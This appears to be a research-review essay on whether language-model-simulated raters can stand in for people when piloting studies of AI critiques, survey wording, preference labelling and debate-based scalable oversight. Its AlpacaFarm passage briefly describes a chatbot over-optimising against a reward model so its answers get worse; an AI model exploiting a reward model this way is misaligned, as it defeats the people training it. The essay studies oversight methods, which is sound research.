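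If simulated and human gains have a correlation of 0.3, the average human gain on the same items is only 0.3 × 1.75, or 0.53, standard deviations above the mean, which is a gain of about 12 points. Critiques would make people less accurate on roughly 4 of the 20 items.

The human study will show a gain of 12 points rather than 34, but it won't show that the gain over all 200 items is only 4. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, and another team could replicate the result with the same items. The 12-point gain is accurate for those 20 items, but it is three times too large as an estimate of how much critiques help people check AI answers in general.

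The exam studies compare difficulty, not gains, so the 0.3 is an assumption. The real figure could well be lower than the correlation for difficulty, because a gain is the difference between accuracy with and without the aid, and errors in simulating either accuracy carry over into it.

Screening by difficulty can also make a helpful aid look harmful. Suppose the same model simulates the raters and writes the critiques, and it is right about 160 of 200 answers. Its critiques raise people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on those 160 and lower it by 20 points on the other 40, where the critiques are wrong, for an average gain of 4 points. If the team drops the 120 answers that every simulated rater judged correctly, the model is wrong about half of the remaining 80, and its critiques lower people's accuracy by an average of 5 points.

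The team has removed the items that the model does best on, and so has lost many of its most useful critiques. Using a different model for the raters would help only if different items were hard for that model. The agreement that Li and colleagues found between models suggests that the same items would often be hard for both.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how much the choice of items can matter. The researchers tested 3,132 people on difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to AI attempted more questions but were correct about a third as often as those without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. The researchers openly chose such questions to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of its accuracy. Their findings are informative about how people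 treat bad advice, but they don't estimate how AI affects accuracy on ordinary questions. A team that screens its items with a model could unknowingly assemble a milder version of the same set.

Choosing items by human difficulty also changes what a study measures. The persuasion study reported a larger gain after excluding questions that more than 90 percent of people could answer alone. But it based the exclusion on human answers and reported the gain on the full set too, so readers can see how much the exclusion changed the result.

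### When model screening is still useful

Models are good at finding broken items, such as a question with two defensible answers or an item whose official answer is wrong. If several strong models mark the official answer wrong for the same reason, a team member can check that reason. The team can then base its decision on a flaw that a person has confirmed, as with the wording problems that Hazra and colleagues found.

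A strong model's failure is also more informative than its success. In the four exams that Li and colleagues studied, at most 1.3 percent of the questions in the easiest third for people were answered wrongly by most of the models. An item that looks easy to the researchers but that most models get wrong is therefore rare enough to inspect by hand. It may be broken, or the models may lack something that raters will have, such as an image.

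Models can also help to separate very easy items from very hard ones. When Xiong and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B which of two questions was harder, it was right about 64 percent of the time overall, but more than 80 percent of the time for the pairs furthest apart in difficulty. A team could use such comparisons to make sure its set covers a wide range of difficulty, while keeping some unscreened items as a baseline. Most models needed only 10 to 15 comparisons per item to get about 95 percent of the accuracy they reached with 40. But more comparisons don't help a model that judges difficulty poorly. On the physician assistants' exam, the correlation between the weakest model's difficulty estimates and the items' difficulty for humans stayed at about 0.06 whether the model made 5 comparisons per item or 40.

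A more ambitious pilot would look for items that separate good raters from poor ones, a property called discrimination. Difficulty is how often people get an item wrong, whereas discrimination depends on which people get it wrong. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested whether models can identify this property in reading-comprehension questions, and they did poorly. The paper also cites earlier findings that simulated students can have suitably low scores and still miss different questions and choose different wrong answers than real students do.

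Acquaye and colleagues recommend screening questions with simulated students before expensive human testing, using 50 per question for quick revisions and 300 to check promising questions. This is sensible for a large pool of maths questions, where the correlations are high and most questions will go through human testing anyway, but less so for 200 AI answers on mixed topics, because a small human pilot can estimate their difficulty well.

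Suppose raters get an average of 60 percent of these items right, and the items' true accuracy rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With two human judgements per item, the share of correct judgements would have a correlation of about 0.53 with the true rates, slightly better than the best model predictions on the medical exams. With five, the correlation would be about 0.71. If each person judges 20 items, getting two judgements on each of the 200 candidate items would take 20 raters, and getting five would take 50.

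## Can simulated raters improve the wording and instructions?

Simulated raters can help a team find ambiguous wording, but they can't confirm that people will understand or follow the final version. Improving the wording is still the safest use of a simulated pilot, because the team can check each suggestion itself. If a simulated rater takes "error" to include spelling mistakes, the team can reread the instruction and decide within a minute whether a person might do the same.

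### How UnexpectedParrots looks for flaws

Hazra and colleagues built their system, UnexpectedParrots, around this kind of check. Its 50 personas run on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because the system needs the reasoning the model generates before each answer. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, searches this reasoning for signs that personas interpreted a question in conflicting ways or couldn't find an answer option that fit them.

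The second model uses a checklist of known design errors. It reports each suspected flaw with a severity rating and quotations from the personas' reasoning, and suggests questions missing from the study. The researcher accepts or rejects each point and can add comments. The system then rewrites only what the researcher selected, and the researcher can run the new draft through the process again.

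Hazra and colleagues tested the system on a survey experiment that one of them was developing about AI-generated misinformation. The survey had 112 questions, counting each row of a grid separately. They compared the system's criticisms with those from Claude Opus 4.6, which reviewed the survey without any simulated respondents, and from a $200 human pilot, in which six people from Prolific took the survey and commented on its questions. Four of the paper's authors, excluding the survey's designer, rated each criticism from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously compromise the results).

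| | UnexpectedParrots | AI review without simulation | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms of existing questions | 82 | 34 | 103 |
| Average quality (0 to 3) | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.53 |
| Suggested additions | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The simulation found more flaws than the AI review, but its criticisms were not significantly better on average. It found 49 flaws rated 2 or 3 that the AI review missed, while the AI review found 11 that the simulation missed. On the 14 questions that all three methods criticised, the simulation's criticisms scored significantly higher than those from the other two methods.

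Some of this advantage may come from the newer version of Claude rather than the simulated respondents, because the system used Opus 4.8 to find flaws and the AI review used Opus 4.6. The raters had also helped create the system. The paper reports ratings of the criticisms but doesn't test whether the revised questions produce better data from people.

The human pilot was a weak comparison. The instructions asked for criticism, but according to the paper only two of the six participants gave any. People who misunderstand a question often don't realise it, so asking them to point out flaws is a poor way to find misunderstandings.

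### What 12 researchers did with the criticisms

Hazra and colleagues also had 12 experienced researchers use the system on their own studies, which covered populations in the United States, India, Ethiopia and Tanzania. Of the 11 who answered the follow-up questions, nine found it at least moderately useful, and seven said that many or most of its criticisms identified real problems. Four thought it took less time than reviewing the study themselves, but five thought it took more.

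The system rated 46 percent of the flaws in existing questions as highly severe, but only 21 percent kept that rating after the researchers reviewed them. One researcher explained that an odd question was a joke meant to keep people going through a long questionnaire.

The best evidence that the system finds real problems comes from a survey of women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. Women who had said they owned no phone were later asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, and had to answer "No". A simulated respondent's reasoning revealed this mistake, which the researcher had recently found and fixed during fieldwork.

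The simulated personas were less convincing than their criticisms. A researcher working on India complained that the personas resembled a 1980s stereotype but thought the criticisms were accurate.

### Do the simulated readers need to be realistic?

Hazra and colleagues argue that if people can read a question in several incompatible ways, the same answer can mean different things, so the question is faulty whether a real or a simulated rater came up with the readings. This is a good reason to take a simulated misreading seriously even when the persona is a caricature, but the argument holds only if some real participants would read the question that way too.

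The simulated respondents produced a median of 430 words of reasoning per question, far more thought than a rater paid by the task is likely to give it. Almost any sentence has a second meaning if you study it long enough, so some of the ambiguities the simulated respondents find will never confuse a human rater.

Fixing a harmless ambiguity has a downside, because clarifications make the text longer. One of the system's revisions lengthened a question from 24 words to 39, partly by adding that an exact judgement wasn't necessary. A few such additions do little harm, but 20 of them can make a short page of instructions so long that raters skip it. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) lists complicated instructions as a risk to data quality because people may ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

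Disagreement among simulated readers can reveal a flaw in a question, but agreement is weak evidence that the question is clear, especially when all the personas run on the same model. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) tested models on 20 questions with planted flaws. The best method, a guided simulation of how a respondent would think through each question, found 75 percent of the flaws with few false alarms. Results varied with the prompt and the model, and open-weight models found more of the flaws but were much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones.

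Suppose the instructions for the critique study contain eight flaws, and the simulation finds six. The team fixes those and runs the simulation again. If the model misses the same two flaws each time, the second run will find nothing wrong. Revising until the simulated readers agree therefore removes only the flaws that the model can detect.

Models may also flag too few problems when they review questions without simulating respondents. Roberts and colleagues had GPT-4 check 118 draft questions against a standard list of 27 possible problems. GPT-4 found an average of 3.5 problems per question, compared with 6.3 for students and 12.1 for an expert. The gap was particularly large for instructions, where GPT-4 reported 5 percent of all possible problems and the expert 29 percent.

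A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came much closer to the experts on a subset of 30 questions. It reported 20 percent of possible instruction problems, compared with an average of 23 percent for three experts. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, so there is no definitive list of flaws to score a model against.

### Can a simulation compare two versions of a question?

Using simulated raters to test whether a change in wording changes answers is riskier than using them to look for ambiguity. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or letters in each of the 30 moral scenarios mentioned in the previous section, so that its meaning changed a great deal. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". 374 people rated either the original or the reworded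 scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.9 to −3.8. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, still did no better than Llama overall.

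A team could make a similar change by accident, for example by changing "any error" to "any serious error" in the instructions for the critique study. Many answers that counted as wrong would then count as right. If simulated raters gave nearly the same marks under both versions, the change would seem harmless. Models can also overreact to wording. Schröder and colleagues cite earlier work in which the framing of moral scenarios shifted models' judgements more than people's.

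All four models are old, and current ones would probably distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, including one in which someone closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The results are a reason to distrust simulated comparisons of wording, but they give little evidence about whether a model can find an ambiguous phrase. Schröder and colleagues still think models could be useful for pilot testing and refining materials, provided that researchers check the output.

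### An instruction that models follow and people miss

Suppose the draft instructions for the critique study tell raters to mark an answer wrong "if it contains an error". Some simulated raters count spelling mistakes and others count only false claims, so the team rewrites the rule: "Mark an answer wrong if any factual claim in it is false, even if its conclusion is correct. Ignore spelling." The prompt repeats this rule with every item, and all the simulated raters now apply it.

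A human rater sees the instructions once and may only skim them. Someone who misses the words "even if its conclusion is correct" may judge each answer by its conclusion alone. Suppose 5 of the 20 answers have a correct conclusion but contain a false detail, and 40 percent of raters miss the rule. In the group without critiques, raters who know the rule catch the false detail in three of the five answers, while those who missed it mark all five as right. Missing the rule therefore lowers a rater's accuracy by 3 answers out of 20, or 15 percentage points, and the group's average by 6 points.

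In the other group, a critique that points out a false date may prompt some of these raters to go back and check whether the date matters. If half of them do, and then catch as many false details as the raters who knew the rule, the group's average rises by 3 points. The study will count this rise as a benefit of critiques, although the critiques only made up for an instruction that raters missed. The error is nearly as large as the 4-point gain the study is meant to measure.

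The simulated pilot doesn't reveal the problem, because none of its raters missed the rule. The team could avoid the problem by relabeling the "right" and "wrong" buttons as "everything in it is true" and "something in it is false", which puts the rule where even a hurried rater has to look.

Asking a model where people are likely to go wrong may work better than watching it do the task. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) had a model carry out tasks in mobile apps, as a usability tester would. The model navigated the apps well but didn't behave like a person. When prompted to look for likely points of failure, though, it could help predict the ones people had identified.

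### What a model can't rehearse

**Rushing and dropping out.** *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) used a simulation to shorten a human study in which participants edited AI-written summaries to suit a particular audience. The simulated results levelled off early, so the researchers gave people 10 summaries instead of 20. Of the 76 people they recruited, 12 didn't finish. They excluded another 18 who took less than five minutes, too little time to read everything, and 16 who didn't change the first summary, leaving 30 participants.

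The exclusion rules were strict, so other studies may lose fewer people. But at the same rate, the critique study would have to recruit nearly 1,000 raters per group to end up with the 393 it needs. Exclusions were also most common in the condition where the software took longest to load. If critiques load slowly, the group that sees them may lose its least patient raters, which would make the two groups no longer comparable.

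The 30 remaining participants took 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 minutes. The team needs to know how long people take to set the pay and session length, but can't predict it from a model's running time. Gröner and Chiou also saw signs of fatigue. In one condition, everyone seemed to cut sentences with little or no rephrasing. When writing for children, the simulated editors produced summaries almost twice as long as people's.

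Telling a model to read badly doesn't reliably make it do so. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models took reading-comprehension tests while playing school pupils. Scores from two Gemini models clustered near the maximum, while real pupils' scores varied widely. The more capable model's scores varied less than the other's.

**Confusion with the interface.** *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated clicks with those of 3,431 people in 12 usability studies. Participants saw a picture of a screen and clicked where they would go to complete a task. The distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from that of real clicks in 53 percent of the tasks. Detailed personas and a newer reasoning model did not meaningfully improve the match. All three researchers work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such studies with people,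 so they have an interest in this result.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks of getting help from an AI agent. The simulated users volunteered more information, objected less when something went wrong and often gave higher ratings. A simulated rater may similarly keep politely following instructions that would annoy a person into guessing or giving up.

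Simulated raters can understate how often people don't know an answer. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to predict answers to a Baltimore survey before it took place. The simulation predicted that 4 percent of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56 percent. A team that drops the "can't tell" option because no simulated rater chose it may force many human raters to guess.

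### Asking people what they understood

The established way to test questions with people is cognitive interviewing, in which a researcher asks them how they arrived at their answers. *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (QRCA Views, 2026), a guide in a trade magazine, divides answering into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving information from memory, forming a judgement and matching it to an answer option. In the critique study, an interviewer could learn that a rater understood the rule but had no suitable button for an answer that was mostly right.

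A few interviews are enough to find common misunderstandings. If 40 percent of raters misread an instruction, and an interview always reveals it, five interviews have a 92 percent chance of finding the problem. If only 5 percent misread it, ten interviews have a 40 percent chance. Simulated raters may therefore be most useful for suggesting rare misreadings, while interviews help show which misreadings real people have.

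Bafna and colleagues similarly propose using simulations to shortlist survey questions and saving cognitive interviews for the questions on the shortlist. Their simulation ranked 22 new questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but it didn't test whether people understood them.

However, interviews can miss inattention, because people tend to read more carefully when someone is sitting with them. To learn whether raters skip the rule about false details, the team has to let some of them do the task alone, on the real platform and for the real pay, then ask them what the rule was.

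## What happened when the same feedback or oversight study was run on models and on people?

Simulated raters sometimes lead to the same decision as human raters and sometimes to the opposite one. They ranked methods for training chatbots almost exactly as people did, but they made a writing assistant look useful when it didn't clearly help its human users. People judged factual claims better after reading a debate between two AI models, but most model judges did not, so a simulated pilot could easily have led researchers to abandon a study worth running.

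These studies compare model judges with human judges. None of them tests piloting itself, which would require planning some human studies with a simulated pilot and others without one, then seeing which turned out better. We therefore have to infer what a researcher would have decided from the simulation alone. In two cases, however, the researchers carried design choices over from the simulation to the human study.

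### Preference labels from a simulated crowd

Developers have many methods for training a chatbot on raters' choices between two answers, and comparing these methods on human labels is expensive. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm, a simulator that let researchers develop a method on labels from language models, at $6 per 1,000, and pay for human labels only once the method worked.

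The simplest version was a single GPT-4 prompt. It matched the majority choice of three human raters 65 percent of the time, about as often as another human rater did (66 percent). But it was far too consistent. When the team compared one label with the majority of three others from the same source, people differed from the majority about 35 percent of the time and the GPT-4 prompt only 10 percent.

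Dubois and colleagues therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several models, with different prompt formats and examples. They also flipped a quarter of the pool's labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. Disagreement rose to 26 percent for the pool alone and 43 percent with the flips, compared with 35 percent among human annotators.

To test the simulator, the researchers trained models with the same methods on simulated and on human labels. They then measured how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Simulated raters judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.98, or 0.94 for only the models the team had trained. The 0.98 partly reflects how widely the models varied in quality. The weakest won 6.5 percent of its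 human comparisons and GPT-4 won 70 percent, so almost any sensible rater could tell those two apart.

Comparing the gains from individual methods is a harder test. The table shows how much each method changed the win rate of the same starting model.

| Training method | Gain with simulated raters | Gain with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 10.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Generating 1,024 answers and keeping the best | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
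| Training on the best generated answers | 5.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Training on the preferred answer in each pair | −0.1 points | −6.4 points |

The simulation put the gains in the right order, but it was close on size only for the largest. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so some of the mismatch could be chance. But if the human gain really is 1.4 points, a team that chose its sample size to detect the simulated gain of 5.2 points would collect about a fourteenth of the comparisons it needs.

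A researcher would have chosen reinforcement learning after seeing either these simulated results alone or the human results, but would have decided differently after using the single GPT-4 prompt. Most of these methods train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the chatbot starts giving answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and its answers get worse.

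This happened with human labels and with labels from the noisy pool, but not with labels from the single prompt. With the single-prompt labels, keeping the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, and there seemed to be no reason to stop early. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. The raters' variance directly affects the result of an experiment like this, so a pilot with too little variance can miss the main problem.

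Although the noisy pool was better for rehearsing the experiment, its labels were worse for training a chatbot that people would like. A chatbot trained on them won 43 percent of its comparisons judged by people, slightly less than before training, while one trained on the single prompt's labels won 50 percent.

### The same amount of disagreement about different things

Even if random flips bring the total disagreement to the human level, they don't make simulated raters disagree about the same items as people, or for the same reasons.

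Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. Everyone agrees on 50 of them. Each of the other 50 pairs has a short answer and a long one, and half of the raters always choose the short one while the other half always choose the long one. Two raters picked at random will disagree on 25 pairs on average. Now suppose simulated raters all share one preference, but each flips about 15 percent of their labels at random. Two of them will also disagree on about 25 pairs on average.

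A team could conclude from this simulation that five labels per pair are enough, because the majority of five would match the shared preference about 97 percent of the time. Among people, the majority on each of the 50 disputed pairs would depend on which five raters saw it. Collecting 50 labels per pair would only make it clearer that people are split. The team might also treat the disagreement as noise, average the labels, and train a chatbot to give medium-length answers, which nobody prefers.

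The 13 simulated annotators differ in more than noise, because each combination of model and prompt has its own tendencies. Dubois and colleagues also found that the pool and the crowdworkers shared a bias toward longer answers. But a realistic total amount of disagreement doesn't show that the pool contains the same factions as a human crowd, and a study of how preferences differ between raters depends on those factions.

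### An interface for comparing long answers

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that helps raters compare two long answers. It splits each answer into single claims, fades those least relevant to the question, and links similar claims in the two answers. The team tested the idea on simulated annotators before running a study with people.

In the simulation, a language model scored the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, either as a whole or claim by claim. A formula then turned the two scores into a choice:

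probability of choosing A = e^(β × score of A) ÷ (e^(β × score of A) + e^(β × score of B))

Shi and colleagues ran a simulated annotator on 50 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences. They set β, which controls how closely the annotator follows the scores, with 0 meaning that it guesses. If A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6, the annotator picks A 55 percent of the time when β is 2 and 73 percent when β is 10. The full version of the interface performed best at every level of β, and splitting the answers into claims always helped when β was below 2. They plotted the simulated accuracy but did not state the gain in percentage points.

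Part of that gain may come from how the claim scores are combined. The paper describes the claim-by-claim score as an average, but its formula adds the claim scores up. Suppose A has ten claims that score 0.7 each and B has ten that score 0.6. At a β of 2, the annotator picks A 55 percent of the time if the scores are averaged, but 88 percent of the time if they are added up to 7 and 6. If the simulation used totals, splitting an answer into claims would make a careless annotator more consistent even if it revealed nothing new about the answer.

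The human study still found a benefit. When 160 people from Prolific compared answers with and without the interface, they agreed with the preference recorded in the dataset 66.3 percent of the time with it and 61.6 percent without it. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with the interface.

A researcher relying on the simulation alone would have gone ahead with the interface, and the human data support that choice. But the simulation didn't model reading time, so the researcher would have had no reason to ask whether the same money would be better spent on more, quicker labels.

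The items for the human study also came from the simulation. The team removed pairs that needed specialist knowledge and kept 10 of the 50. It filtered them by topic rather than by the simulated annotators' results, so it avoided favouring items on which the simulation showed a large gain. But if the gain varied between items as much as in the critique study, where the standard deviation was 15 points, the standard error with only ten items would be 4.7 points, as large as the gain.

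In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7 percent with the full interface, 65.7 percent without the links and 63.0 percent without the fading. The simulation had also put the full version ahead of the one without links. But people made only 108 judgements with each version, so those two versions differed by a single correct judgement, which is weak evidence that the links help.

### A writing assistant that learned from simulated users

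Gröner and Chiou give the clearest example of a simulation shaping a human study. They halved the number of summaries each person edited and reduced the number of target audiences from four to two.

The study compared two ways for a writing assistant to learn a user's style from the user's edits. One gives the assistant the unedited and edited versions of the last five summaries, and the other keeps a running list of the user's preferences. If the assistant learns, the user should have less to change, so the study measured how closely each edited summary resembled its unedited version.

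With GPT-4o playing the users, both methods needed only one edited summary to outperform an assistant that learned nothing, and then stopped improving. With people, the method based on past edits showed no significant improvement between the first and last summaries. The running-list method did improve, but people in that group had mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou were not confident in the result. They concluded that neither method was worth the extra computing, which contradicts the simulation. A researcher who saw only the simulated results would have adopted one of the methods and assumed that it needed only one example.

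GPT-4o's edits were easy to learn from because they were more extreme and more consistent than people's. An assistant would probably need more examples to learn the style of a less consistent person, but the shortened study gave it fewer. The study was shortened because learning levelled off early, which may have happened only because the users were simulated.

The human result is also weak evidence. After exclusions, the three groups had 8, 9 and 13 people. A comparison of 9 people with 13 has 80 percent power only if the standardised effect is about 1.2 or larger, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

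The outcome measure also works differently for people and for simulated users. A summary that the user leaves unchanged gets a perfect score, but people may leave a summary unchanged either because it is good or because they don't want to bother editing it. GPT-4o instead rewrote summaries that were already suitable, until the researchers added a step that first asked it whether any editing was necessary. You couldn't detect either problem from the average scores of a simulated pilot.

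### How debate works, and what earlier experiments found

The same issue arises in experiments on scalable oversight, many of which study debate. In a debate, two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

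*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar hidden text and found that debate helped both human judges and weaker models, so a pilot on simulated judges would have correctly predicted the direction of the human result. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak models as judges and found that, when no information was hidden, debate did not consistently beat answering directly.

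People and models are in a similar position when a text is hidden from them, since neither has access to its contents. Carro and colleagues instead used questions about the real world, which models can often already answer.

### What debate did for people

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words. The team ran five experiments with a total of 507 people and more than 40 experiments with model judges.

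In the main human experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read a debate about it on their own and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen people changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. Another 80 people heard from a single consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although their average confidence rose by 16 points.

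The 16-point gain from debate may be an overestimate, because people started below 50 percent and random guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate alone before they discussed it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 points in one and by 4 in the other. Across all 324 people in the three experiments, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. This gain of 10 points is a much more reliable estimate than the 16-point figure.

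Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their data don't establish this. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). They note that final accuracy was almost the same as in the main experiment. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two experiments runs from −15 to +13 points, so debate might help much less on related questions than on the question debated.

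### What debate did for model judges

The table shows the accuracy of five commercial models before and after the same kind of debate. In the first set of runs, the models answered without being assigned a belief. In the second, they were prompted to hold a general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The belief was true in half the runs and false in the rest, which imitates a group of people with mixed views. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

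| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

These results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests, with significant gains in three of the ten cases. Without an assigned belief, all three small open-weight models tested became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

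If a team had piloted the human study on one of these models and planned to continue only if the simulated judges improved significantly, it would have dropped the study in seven of the ten cases. With Claude Sonnet 4, it would probably have concluded that debate confuses judges, and it would not have collected the human data needed to correct that conclusion.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and an assigned belief, the same team would have seen a gain of about 10 points and gone ahead. That matches the gain across the 324 people, but the team couldn't have known beforehand to trust this model. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-4o, yet with an assigned belief it showed almost no gain.

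Models that answered without an assigned belief had little room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9 percent of the time before the debate, so it could have gained at most 7.1 percentage points. The questions were hard for people but easy for the models, so a team that screened them on models might have thrown most of them out.

### Why an assigned belief is different from a real one

Assigning beliefs brought the models' starting accuracy down to about 50 percent, close to people's. But models and people still differed greatly in how strongly the general belief determined the answer to the specific question.

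| Judge and general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, true belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People, false belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |

Before the debate, the gap between the two groups was 42 points for people and 78 for Claude. The same pattern appears in simulated surveys, where a persona explains far more of the variation in a model's answers than the same attributes explain in people's answers. A person who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist may still vaguely remember Concorde, while a model playing that person tends to doubt everything related to supersonic aircraft.

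People with a false belief improved the most after the debate, while Claude, when assigned a false belief, became slightly less accurate. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and people who start at 20 percent accuracy have plenty of room to improve. Still, the changes went in opposite directions, which suggests a problem with role-play. The models were instructed to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues note that a model may treat these instructions as conflicting. A model that keeps its false belief may be following its role faithfully, so its answer is weak evidence of whether the debate would persuade a person who holds that belief.

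Models seem to resolve the conflict differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent.

### Groups of judges

The team also tested whether several judges do better than one. For people, it formed 72 groups of three after the fact from individuals who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. Giving more weight to confident votes raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, the same rule raised accuracy only from 52.5 to 55.3 percent, and the gain was not significant.

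Weighted voting gave the highest final accuracy both for people and for three-judge panels of Claude, so a researcher could have used the simulation to choose it over other ways of combining judges. But the simulated gain was a seventh of the human one, so a sample size calculated from it would have been about 50 times too large, which would probably have led a team to give up on the human study.

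Discussion affected people and models differently too. People's accuracy hardly changed after they discussed the debate in a chat room (63.0 percent before and 62.2 after). When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their group accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The fall came mainly from panels where most judges had been assigned a true belief, and accuracy on those panels dropped from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved during discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. A simulated pilot could therefore have shown that discussion lowers accuracy or raises it, depending on how the team assembled the panel, and neither finding would have matched the human result.

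### A debate study in which model judges improved

Five months earlier, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about model judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

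The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Carro and colleagues asked which of two factual statements is true, and a judge who doesn't know the facts can't check them within the debate. In the programming and logic tasks, the judge sees the problem and the solution, so it can test a critic's objection, for example by working through an input that the critic says makes the program fail. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, while Carro and colleagues' debaters had to defend the statement they were given, whether or not it was true.

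Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models and scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them.

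This experiment is the closest of these to the critique study, especially since almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. But the results would be hard to use as a pilot for human raters, because the gain varied with the prompt and the models. For one pair of Qwen models, the gain was 14.0 points with the main prompt and 7.3 points with a simpler one. Planning for the smaller gain would require nearly four times as many raters. With a pair of OpenAI's open-weight models, the gain was 1.4 points and not significant, so a team that piloted with them might have dropped the study.

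Elasky and colleagues did not test human judges, but their two conditions suggest that a human study should measure whether the critic has knowledge that the raters lack and whether the raters check its claims. Researchers can partly test the first on models, by measuring the critic's accuracy, but the second depends on how people behave when they are tired, busy or impressed by a confident critique.

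### When people look for evidence that the AI is right

Checking an answer can also mislead people. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that such answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong.

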